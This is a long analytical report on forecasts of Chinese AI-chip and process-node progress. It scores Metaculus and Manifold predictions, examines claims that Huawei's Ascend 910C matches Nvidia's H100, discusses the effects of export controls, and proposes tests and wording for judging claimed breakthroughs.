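The June 2026 figure comes from Metaculus' *Chinese volume production using EUV by 2033?*, which lists forecasts for related questions. The forecast fell partly because the deadline was approaching. Forecasters had also learned more about SMIC's newest process, N+3, which TechInsights examined in late 2025 and found to be well short of other companies' 5 nm processes.

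The 79% forecast looks too confident even without hindsight. SMIC's previous process, N+2, had a density of about 93 million, so SMIC needed an improvement of about 60% in little more than a year. The step from N+2 to N+3 took about two years and improved density by 22%. Even matching TSMC's 5 nm process wouldn't have been enough, since its density is only about 138 million by the measure Ahmad and Wagner use.

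But people could dispute the outcome, depending on which count is used. By Huawei's own count, even the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro passes 150 million. The two-layer Kirin 9050 Pro, on sale since October 2026, passes it by both Huawei's count and the industry measure.

"No" is still the more sensible answer because the question is about a process, and according to Li, Huawei says it achieved the stacked chip's 55% gain at the same process node.

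The threshold also makes sense only for logic. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's most compact memory cell fits six transistors into 0.026 square micrometres, or 231 million per square millimetre. If memory counted, SMIC would pass the threshold without stacking, but so would TSMC's 7 nm process from 2018. The distinction matters for the Kirin 9050 Pro because, as Downing notes, its lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits.

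### 5, 3 and 2 nm before 2030

Another question, posted on Metaculus by the user DerMannOhneEigenschaften, asked which of three node thresholds a Chinese factory would reach in volume production before 2030.

| Node | September 2024 | By January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm or better | 98% | 99% | 85% |
| 3 nm or better | 81% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 nm or better | 28% | 49% | 44% |

The forecast for 5 nm is reasonable. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, and SMIC has three years left.

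The 3 nm forecast is harder to justify. Two more improvements as large as the last one would take SMIC from 113 million transistors per square millimetre to about 169 million, compared with 224 million for TSMC's N3P. SMIC would probably need EUV machines to reach a higher density, and the same forecasters expect those machines sooner than most specialists do.

SMIC could also call a process "3 nm" whatever its transistor density. Huawei already describes its density target for 2031 as equivalent to the 1.4 nm generation. A question that accepts a company's label could therefore resolve "yes" even if the company's transistors are less dense than TSMC's.

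*China produces 3nm chips before 2027?*, a question on the play-money site Manifold, partly guards against this by relying on credible outside sources such as SemiAnalysis and not accepting company press reports. In 2025 Manifold users gave it a 39% chance. They gave 11% to a similar question about SMIC with a deadline one year earlier. SMIC's best process at the end of 2025 was still 7 nm, so the 11% forecast scores 0.01. The 39% forecast will score 0.15 unless a 3 nm process appears by the end of 2026.

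### A frontier model trained on Chinese chips

The third question was whether, if a Chinese company trained a frontier AI model before 2027, it would train one mainly on Chinese chips. The forecast was 54% in autumn 2024, when Metaculus showed 22 forecasters, and had risen to 71% by March 2025. It was about 85% by early September 2025 and 80% on 7 November.

LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained entirely on domestic chips, might settle the question, depending on how Metaculus interprets "frontier" and "Chinese".

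Metaculus' standard for "frontier" may be fairly low. Its question *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) resolved "yes" in February 2024, when Chinese models were far weaker than LongCat. LongCat should meet the standard if it is fixed, but might not if it rises with the best models in the world.

Meituan's chips may also contain dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, as Huawei's older Ascend chips did. They would qualify under a rule that counts any Chinese design, but might not under one that requires Chinese manufacturing. If the answer is "yes", the 80% forecast will score 0.04 and the 54% forecast will score 0.21.

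### What has resolved so far

At least three of the tournament's questions have an official outcome.

| Question | Last forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier Chinese AI model before 2027 | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A Chinese frontier model trained on American cloud computing before 2025 | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| A Chinese company makes a large order of American or allied AI chips before 2027 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |

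None of the three is a test of a forecast about Chinese chipmaking. The first also resolved only five weeks after it opened, so it is weak evidence of how accurately the crowd forecasts several years ahead.

The crowd did worst on the question about an order of foreign chips. In autumn 2024 it put the chance at only 31 to 33%, though about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally that year. Over the whole life of the question, the crowd scored −11.3 on Metaculus's baseline scale, where always answering 50% scores zero. Some forecasters may have expected such orders but doubted that anyone would report one publicly.

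The matching question about Chinese chips was still open in November 2025, the date of the latest available copy, with a forecast of 99.9%. According to *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips*, a Manifold version of the same question, it requires a credible report that a Chinese company has ordered more than 20,000 AI chips "domestically designed and fabricated". Huawei's shipments make such an order almost certain by now. But many of Huawei's earlier chips used TSMC dies, so a report of a large Ascend order didn't necessarily satisfy the rule. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, which should make the question easier to settle.

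### Huang, McGuire and the size of the gap

The best-known public prediction came from Jensen Huang in September 2025. He rejected the idea that China was two or three years behind and told the BG2 podcast, "They're nanoseconds behind us," according to Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us*. Taken literally, this is false by every measure of chip performance used so far. If he meant it as rhetoric, it is barely a prediction and can't be scored, because he named no product, measure or date.

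Huang made a more specific and much more defensible claim in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said Nvidia's chips were unquestionably better, but that Chinese manufacturers would continue to advance beyond 7 nm.

McGuire, the former US official, replied to the podcast remark in an interview with ChinaTalk. He called it "patently false" and gave forecasts that outsiders can check:

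- Huawei would not have a chip as good as Nvidia's H100 until the last quarter of 2027, five years after Nvidia.
- In the third quarter of 2027, Nvidia would release a chip with 26 times the performance of Huawei's chip of that year.
- To match Nvidia's total computing power in 2027, Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips.

Huawei's newer roadmap makes the first two predictions look too pessimistic. The Ascend 960DT, which should match the H100's FP8 speed, is now due in the first quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of the FP4 speed of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra is 9.5 times the 960DT's planned speed and just under five times the 960PR's. Huawei has announced both chips but not released them, so McGuire may still prove right.

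McGuire's broader conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratio. If Nvidia makes 7.5 million chips in 2027 and each is five times as fast as a Huawei chip, Huawei would need 37.5 million chips to match it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026.

McGuire also explained why an American company might exaggerate Chinese progress. Once Washington began to consider allowing sales of chips only slightly better than China's best, the company could gain access to the Chinese market by persuading officials that Chinese chips were good.

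### Predictions that China will catch up or break free

Some analysts predict that China will soon have enough AI hardware of its own, even if it isn't the best. The technology research firm Futurum predicts in its essay *Escape Velocity* (2026) that American controls will stop limiting Chinese AI in 2028. It thinks China already has the energy and researchers it needs, and expects it to have good enough memory and AI chips in 2027 or 2028 and good enough software between 2028 and 2030.

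Futurum's main evidence is its estimate that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost 14-fold, from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. But many of those chips contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, so their sales, though good evidence of demand for Ascend, are poor evidence that China can make the chips without foreign parts.

Two of Futurum's other assumptions already look doubtful:

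- It expects SMIC to reach production yields on a 5 nm process by the end of 2027. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 will probably take longer than N+3 did. N+3 reached phones about two years after N+2, so N+4 would arrive in late 2027 at the very earliest, and more likely in 2028 or later.
- It expects buyers to choose Ascend for inference because Chinese chips cost a quarter as much as Nvidia's. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for the 950DT, close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's much faster B300.

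An earlier forecast from TechInsights also went wrong. In *The Chip Insider®– Huawei announces 5nm*, Hutcheson (2025) accepted in June 2025 that Huawei had reached 5 nm, a quarter earlier than he had predicted in 2023. He wrote that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept gaining a quarter on each node. He added that copying a known solution is cheaper than inventing one, and that Huawei's research budget of about $25 billion buys more in China than it would in the United States.

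Six months later, TechInsights' own laboratory found that Huawei's newest phone chip used a 7 nm process, and TechInsights later judged SMIC to be further behind than it had been in 2023. The forecast for 2031 had extended a trend from a starting point that proved wrong. Hutcheson's arguments about cost may still hold, but they don't give a date.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that N+3 won't be viable for data-centre chips, because yields will be too low on dies much larger than a phone chip's. A teardown of a widely sold Ascend chip made on N+3 would prove the prediction wrong.

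Other predictions give the forecaster too much control over how they are judged. The Forbes columnist Rob Toews predicted that in 2026 China's AI chip industry would make "significant strides" without coming close to Nvidia. Manifold users gave this a 64% chance. Manifold's *China’s AI chip sector make significant strides* explains that the market resolves according to what Toews later writes about the prediction, so users are partly forecasting how generously he will judge himself.

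### Do export controls slow Chinese chips or speed them up?

Toews and Huang both think the controls will backfire. Toews says that losing access to American chips convinced China's leaders that they had to build their own. Huang said in an October 2025 interview reported by Fortune (2025) that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China. He worries that if they can't use Nvidia's chips, they will write software for Huawei's Ascend chips, which could gradually gain the advantage that CUDA now gives Nvidia.

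Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production. That is true, but production could have grown because China had made chips a national priority years before the 2022 controls and because worldwide demand for AI chips soared after them.

McGuire argues that Huawei's slow progress since it lost access to TSMC shows the export controls are working. The American AI company Anthropic also credits them with protecting democracies' lead in computing power. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI labs, so it has an interest in the outcome, as Nvidia does on the other side.

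The two sides are partly talking about different policies. A ban on selling Nvidia chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, which could help China's chip industry. A ban on EUV machines, HBM and TSMC's services holds the industry back by making it harder for Huawei to supply those customers.

Comparing Chinese output before and after the export controls can't show whether they slowed or helped Chinese chipmakers, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Suppose Huawei makes 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Without the controls, it might have made 3 million with access to TSMC and Korean memory, or it might have sold only 300,000 because Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips. The controls would have slowed Huawei down in the first case and helped it in the second.

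Phone chips are a cleaner comparison, because Huawei's phone business was always going to buy them, and they show that losing TSMC set Huawei back. In 2020 TSMC made Huawei's best phone chip on a 5 nm process. In 2025 Huawei's best phone chip used SMIC's N+3, which is less dense than TSMC's 5 nm.

The history of chip-design software gives some support to the other side. The US blacklist has cut Huawei off from the leading American tools, which other Chinese companies could mostly still buy. Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei has since designed several generations of phone chips with Chinese tools. The controls evidently led to a replacement that Huawei would otherwise have had less reason to build. But this doesn't show that Huawei has made better chips, or made them sooner, than it would have with the American tools.

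Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two views:

- **More foreign memory.** If Washington allowed HBM exports and Huawei's output jumped, the ban on HBM must have been holding it back. If output barely changed, something else was the main limit.
- **Free access to Nvidia chips.** If Chinese companies could buy them without limits from either government, a fall in Ascend sales and investment would show how much the ban had helped Huawei.
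- **Similar technologies under different rules.** If the controls speed up Chinese development, Chinese suppliers should improve faster in restricted equipment than in equally difficult equipment that anyone can import. So far they lag most in lithography, but that is also the hardest part.

Washington's approval of H200 sales in December 2025 looked like a test of the second kind, but Beijing limited the imports. Toews treats China's reluctance to buy as evidence that the controls had backfired. The reluctance could equally mean that Beijing would have protected its chipmakers whatever Washington did.

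The evidence available in December 2026 suggests that the controls on manufacturing have slowed the progress of Chinese chips. The ban on Nvidia's best products has probably increased Huawei's sales and made its customers more willing to fix its software. But Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so extra demand can raise output only by funding new factories, memory lines and research, which take years. The forecast that the controls will backfire is therefore mainly about the 2030s, and the slow progress of the past few years doesn't refute it.

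### What forecasters overrated and underrated

Forecasters have tended to expect advanced manufacturing too soon. Examples include the density forecasts of 70 to 79%, Hutcheson's acceptance of 5 nm and, less clearly, the 37% chance forecasters gave in 2024 to high-volume Chinese immersion machines before 2026. In the first two cases, people may have relied too much on announcements and press reports that teardowns later contradicted.

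Forecasters have more often underrated how much China could do with the technology it had or could obtain. Several forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output were probably too low by half or more. The Metaculus crowd also underrated the chance of a large order of foreign chips, and in 2024 it gave only slightly better than even odds that a frontier model would be trained on Chinese chips.

The Metaculus crowd corrected its density forecast only after November 2025, with little more than a year to go. Its final score will still be good if the answer is "no", but a policymaker who consulted the tournament in 2024 would have planned for a Chinese process that doesn't exist.

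This pattern is plausible, but a few outcomes can't establish it. Even if 75% for density and 37% for immersion machines were sensible forecasts, there would be about a 16% chance that neither event happened, assuming they were independent (0.25 × 0.63). The actual chance would be higher because both depend on China's access to foreign equipment and expertise.

A fair test needs many more questions. If a crowd correctly gives a 75% chance to each of 20 independent events, about 15 should happen, and the chance of 11 or fewer happening is only about 4%. A result that low would therefore be reasonable evidence of overconfidence. The tournament has far fewer than 20 independent outcomes about Chinese chipmaking.

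The questions about density, the order of domestic chips and the model trained on Chinese chips all have deadlines at the end of December 2026. The answers to the last two may depend more on how many foreign parts a chip can contain and still count as Chinese than on what Chinese companies did.

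## How to tell whether a claimed breakthrough has been established

In April 2025 Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend 910C was comparable to Nvidia's H100. "Comparable" could have meant that the two chips had similar specifications, that they ran real models at similar speeds, or that Chinese companies no longer needed the H100. Each claim needs different evidence. The table lists six tests, from easiest to hardest to pass.

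| Test | Evidence that meets it | How people fake or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip exists | Outsiders have bought or used a working one | A relabelled product, a mock-up or a slide |
| Outsiders know who made it | A laboratory has taken several samples apart | Die photographs, or the nationality of the designer |
| It performs as claimed | Outsiders have run a named model on it and on the rival chip | Theoretical speed, or results divided by theoretical speed |
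| Factories make it in volume | Shipments, yield and the source of the parts | Orders, plans, or chips built from a stockpile |
| Buyers prefer it | Customers who could get either chip chose this one | Sales in a market that restricts the rival |
| It matches the rival's current product | The same performance test against the rival's newest chip | A comparison with an old or weakened chip |

A chip can pass a later test without passing an earlier one. For example, Huawei sold hundreds of thousands of 910Cs before any outsider had published a proper comparison with the H100.

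### What the April 2025 claim was based on

The 910C exists. Huawei gave samples to several technology companies in late 2024, and TechInsights (2025) had one in its laboratory by August 2025. A company's denial can also be misleading. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910C's predecessor, the 910B, did not exist, although TechInsights had reportedly identified its manufacturer.

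The claim that Huawei's chip was comparable to the H100 began as a sales pitch, which Huawei was making to potential clients in August 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Radiocor's *Huawei reportedly readying new AI chip dodging US sanctions*. The April 2025 Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post also ran, relied on unnamed people and, like the Journal's story, described no test. Huawei did not respond to the Reuters story.

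Other reports that month gave conflicting accounts. A week after the Reuters story, *China’s Huawei encroaches further on Nvidia’s turf* (Lim, 2025) described a newer Huawei chip as the one aimed at the H100. In an article the next day, TrendForce put the 910C at 60–70% of the H100's performance but also said that it matched the H100. The article gave the 910C's FP16 speed as 320 TFLOPS, only 32% of the H100's. But the 910C has two logic dies, and if the 320 TFLOPS refers to one of them, the whole chip would reach 640 TFLOPS, or 65% of the H100's speed.

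Later sources give higher speeds, from 752 to 800 TFLOPS. The table takes the 910C's memory figures from *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms, and the H100's FP16 speed and bandwidth from *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix arithmetic.

| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 | 910C as a share of the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed (TFLOPS) | 752–800 | 989 | 76–81% |
| 8-bit speed (trillions of operations per second) | About 1,500 | 1,979 | 76% |
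| Memory | 128 GB | 80 GB | 160% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 96% |

The 8-bit speeds are for different formats. As Cunningham notes, the 910C has no native FP8, so it uses 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) instead.

On paper, "comparable" fairly described the 910C's memory but somewhat overstated its computing speed. Wccftech called similar figures "almost on par" with the H100. The specifications don't show how much of this capacity a model could use in practice.

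### What the teardown showed

Before anyone published a teardown of the 910C, reports summarised by TrendForce described it as a fully in-house chip that SMIC had made on its 7 nm process. Similar reports about the 910B had already turned out to be doubtful. Tom's Hardware compared photographs of the 910B's die with those of the original 910 and presented the 910B as SMIC's work, but TechInsights later reportedly found that TSMC had made it. Photographs of a die show its circuit layout, but two foundries can manufacture the same layout.

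Photographs can mislead people even about how many dies a chip has. Tom's Hardware first took the 910C for a chip with a single computing die, then corrected itself in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

In October 2025 TechInsights reported that it had taken apart several 910Cs and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A forum copy of the full story, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation, and that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts were in different samples. TSMC said the dies appeared to be the same type that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making them.

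The teardown proves that some 910Cs contain foreign silicon, but not that all do. If half of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, two samples chosen at random would both contain TSMC dies a quarter of the time, and five samples would all contain them about 3% of the time. Reuters had reported that SMIC was making some of the chip's main components, and the teardown doesn't rule that out. SemiAnalysis called the 910C "a global chip", with memory from Korea and most of its wafers from TSMC.

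### Where the 60% figure came from

The most widely quoted figure for the 910C's real performance is 60% of the H100's inference speed. Many articles attribute this figure to tests by DeepSeek, but in public sources it traces back to a social media post by someone at another company.

On 27 January 2025, Huawei announced that a version of DeepSeek's R1 model was available on its cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* then quoted a post on X by Yuchen Jin, who wrote that the 910C achieved 60% of the H100's inference performance "from developers experience". Jin added that hand-written code would make it faster. According to Hyperbolic (2024), Jin was a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Hyperbolic, a company that offers AI computing power.

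An article on the WeChat account AGIHunt then presented the figure as a result of DeepSeek's own research, according to Qi in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A later article by Tom's Hardware credited "researchers from DeepSeek" and referred to "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin". It also repeated a spelling mistake from Jin's post, which had called Huawei's CANN software "CUNN". This suggests that the figures in the Tom's Hardware article and Jin's post have the same origin.

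DeepSeek may still have said something similar. xpu.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void* refers to DeepSeek reports that had since been deleted, but says no details were available. None of these articles names the model, number format, prompt length or software behind the figure. xpu.pub also points out that 60% is close to the ratio of the two chips' theoretical speeds, as estimated at the time. The figure could therefore have come from specifications rather than a test.

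People have since used the figure to support claims that Jin's post didn't make. In December 2025 McGuire cited it as evidence that Nvidia's chips were better for training, although the post was about inference. In 2026 Tom's Hardware was still attributing it to "earlier DeepSeek testing". The estimate might be about right for untuned software, but it isn't a measurement anyone can check.

### The tests with a named workload

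The DeepSeek-R1 test by Zuo and colleagues is much better evidence, because the workload is known. The engineers, from Huawei and the start-up SiliconFlow, used 96 Ascend chips to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. They compared the results with published figures for the H100 running SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
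| Reading prompts, tokens per second per chip | 5,655 | 6,288 | 90% |
| Writing answers, tokens per second per chip | 1,943 | 2,172 | 89% |
| Reading prompts, per TFLOPS of theoretical speed | 3.76 | 3.18 | 118% |
| Writing answers, per TFLOPS of theoretical speed | 1.29 | 1.10 | 117% |

The 910C was about 10% slower than the H100 and scored higher only when the engineers divided each chip's results by its theoretical speed. That ratio measures how efficiently the software uses a chip, not how much work the chip does. A chip with a quarter of the H100's theoretical speed and half its output would score twice as high. Tom's Hardware nevertheless reported that Huawei's cluster could outperform systems using the H800 and "the H100 itself".

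The paper's best-known figure for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens per second, is a projection that assumes work is divided perfectly evenly among the model's experts. The default configuration processed 5,655 tokens per second.

Even the 90% is uncertain, because Huawei's engineers didn't run the Nvidia chips themselves. The loads also differed in the test of writing answers, where the H100 served 128 requests at once and took about 56 milliseconds per token, while the 910C served 96 and took 49. Both results depend on the assumption that the system would correctly guess an extra token 70% of the time. The comparison also changes with the baseline. The 910C wrote answers 5% faster than the H800s in DeepSeek's live service, but 16% slower than the H800 in a separate DeepSeek test.

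Using INT8 instead of FP8 could have made the model less accurate, so the team tested it on 16 benchmarks. The scores were close to those of DeepSeek's official service. On one programming test, the Ascend version scored 63.8 and the official one 63.4.

An outside researcher has since run two models based on DeepSeek's V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 devices (Yu, 2026, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*). To get them working, Yu had to make 12 changes to the source code of the serving software and turn off several features that would have increased speed, because they caused errors or crashes. Under sustained load, faults in the chips' low-level code sometimes stopped the service, so a monitoring program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

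One of the services was fastest with about four streams of requests. With six, requests queued and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed. But both models eventually gave correct results, and the one that also handled images matched or beat its reference scores on two benchmarks.

Yu's study is independent, but it can't settle the comparison with the H100 because Yu didn't run the same work on Nvidia chips and chose models that use some of the least mature parts of Huawei's software. Yu also warns that later versions may fix many of the faults. Yu's devices had 64 gigabytes of memory each, so they could have been 910Bs or the separate dies of eight 910Cs.

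### Supply, buyers and the newest rival

Huawei made the 910C in volume. Patel and colleagues estimated that the company would produce 653,000 of them in 2025, though other estimates were much lower. The yield is unknown, although a source told Reuters that SMIC's yield was low, without giving a number.

Much of this output came from Huawei's one-time stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies. That was enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, and fewer after subtracting packaging losses and the dies used in 910Bs. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out within nine months. The shipments therefore show that Huawei could design, assemble and sell the chip in large numbers, but not that Chinese factories could have supplied all its parts.

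The 910C's sales are also weak evidence that buyers preferred it. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Reuters story, predicted that the chip would become the "hardware of choice" for Chinese developers because of Washington's new restriction on Nvidia's H20, not because of the 910C's quality.

The 910C clearly fails the last test. The H100 came out in 2022, and by April 2025 Nvidia was selling the B200, which had nearly three times the 910C's FP16 speed and 2.5 times its memory bandwidth. Matching the H100 would have been an achievement for a company under export controls, but it would still have left Huawei about two and a half years behind.

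### A prediction market that asked two questions at once

Manifold's prediction market *Will China develop domestic GPU with comparable performance to NVIDIA H100* shows how hard it is to settle a vague claim. It would resolve "yes" if a Chinese company made an "official, verifiable announcement" by the end of 2025 that it had developed a GPU (the type of processor Nvidia makes) "of similar capability" to the H100.

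In December 2025 a trader posted the April Reuters story and argued that the market should resolve "yes". On 20 December the market's creator agreed to do so unless someone objected. On 24 December the creator reconsidered, noting that the story was old and that Google's Gemini chatbot had answered "decidedly no". The creator also cited McGuire's analysis, which includes the 60% figure. The trader replied that the bet was on an announcement, "Not if it actually is comparable." The market resolved "no" on 2 January.

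Resolving the question as "no" was defensible because the story quoted unnamed people and Huawei had not commented, so it wasn't an official announcement. The creator gave a different reason. Traders could have made a better case for "yes" with Huawei's own paper, which reported about 90% of the H100's speed on a named model. The creator would still have had to decide whether 90% was "similar" and whether a chip with TSMC dies was "domestic".

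A newer Manifold market, *Will any China-domestic AI chip reach ≥80% of NVIDIA H100 perf*, is more precise. It requires a chip to reach at least 80% of the H100's performance on a public benchmark, measured on a real AI workload, by the end of 2026. In May 2026 it stood at 14%, with only two traders. But its rules accept results in public preprints and reject unverified claims by the manufacturer, and Huawei's paper could count as either one. The rules also don't say whether a "China-domestic" chip must be made in a Chinese factory.

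A version that could be settled might ask: "Will an independent test published in 2027 show that a chip made in mainland China has at least 90% of the Nvidia H100's speed in inference?" It would need these rules:

- **Chip.** Customers can buy it, and an independent teardown has found that all its logic dies came from factories in mainland China. Foreign memory is allowed.
- **Test.** The tester runs the same open-weight model on both chips, with 4,000-token prompts, 1,000-token answers and a limit of 50 milliseconds per output token. The question names the model before trading opens.
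- **Tester.** The organisation runs both chips itself, has no financial ties to either manufacturer and publishes its settings.
- **Result.** The measure is output tokens per second per complete chip. Accuracy on a benchmark named in advance must be within one percentage point of the H100's.
- **No test.** If nobody publishes a qualifying test, the market is cancelled and traders get their money back.

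The last rule prevents a lack of testing from counting as a failure by the chip. A separate market could cover whether anyone will publish such a test. Under these rules, a 2025 version of the question would have been cancelled, because the best available test came from Huawei.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table gives suitable wording for five grades of claim. The Reuters story falls below the lowest grade because Huawei hadn't publicly made the claim, so "unnamed sources say" would be the right wording for it.

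| Grade | Minimum evidence | Suitable wording | The 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A public statement by the company | "Huawei says the chip will…" | Yes |
| Demonstrated | Outsiders have seen or used a working product | "Huawei has built a chip that can…" | Yes |
| Independently measured | An outside test on a named workload | "In a test by X, the chip ran model Y at…" | Not against the H100 |
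| Produced in volume | Credible estimates of shipments, yield and the source of parts | "Huawei shipped about N chips, using dies from…" | Yes, but with foreign parts and an unknown yield |
| Competitive | Free buyers choose it over the rival's current product | "Buyers who can get either chip choose it for…" | No |

Each claim gets its own grade, so one product can have several. For example, LongCat-2.0 is a working model that anyone can test, but its training on 50,000 domestic chips is still only announced.

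Verbs such as "matches", "rivals" and "beats" need a measure and a named product. "The 910C rivals Nvidia" could be true of its memory capacity but false on the measures that matter to a buyer. A reader can check a more specific claim, such as "In Huawei's own test, the 910C ran DeepSeek-R1 about 10% slower than published results for the H100".

### Dismissing real progress

People who have learned to distrust announcements can also overlook real progress. In 2022, TechInsights found a 7 nm SMIC die in a Bitcoin-mining machine, so outsiders already knew that SMIC had a 7 nm process. Many observers were still surprised a year later, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro with a 7 nm processor from SMIC.

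Caution was still reasonable in 2022, because SMIC had made a simple 7 nm chip but nobody had shown whether it could make a complex one in quantity. That lack of evidence didn't justify concluding that SMIC couldn't.

Missing evidence should usually change a forecast less than strong positive evidence does. The table uses invented numbers to show why. It starts with a claim that has a 20% chance of being true and shows how each piece of evidence, taken separately, would change that probability.

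| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company announces success | 90% | 45% | 33% |
| An independent test confirms the claim | 30% | 1% | 88% |
| No independent test confirms it | 70% | 99% | 15% |

The announcement raises the probability that the claim is true only moderately, because companies also announce things that turn out to be false. A confirming test raises it a great deal. The absence of a confirming test lowers it only from 20% to 15%, because in this example most true claims also go untested. If outsiders could easily buy and test the chip, a long period without confirmation would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

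Critics can also use evidence from one test to reject a claim that needs a different test. The TSMC dies in the 910C are a good reason to doubt that China could make the chip alone, but they don't make it slower for the customers who have it. Yu's 12 software changes show that running a new model on Ascend can take a lot of work, but not that the chips are unusable, a conclusion Yu explicitly rejects.
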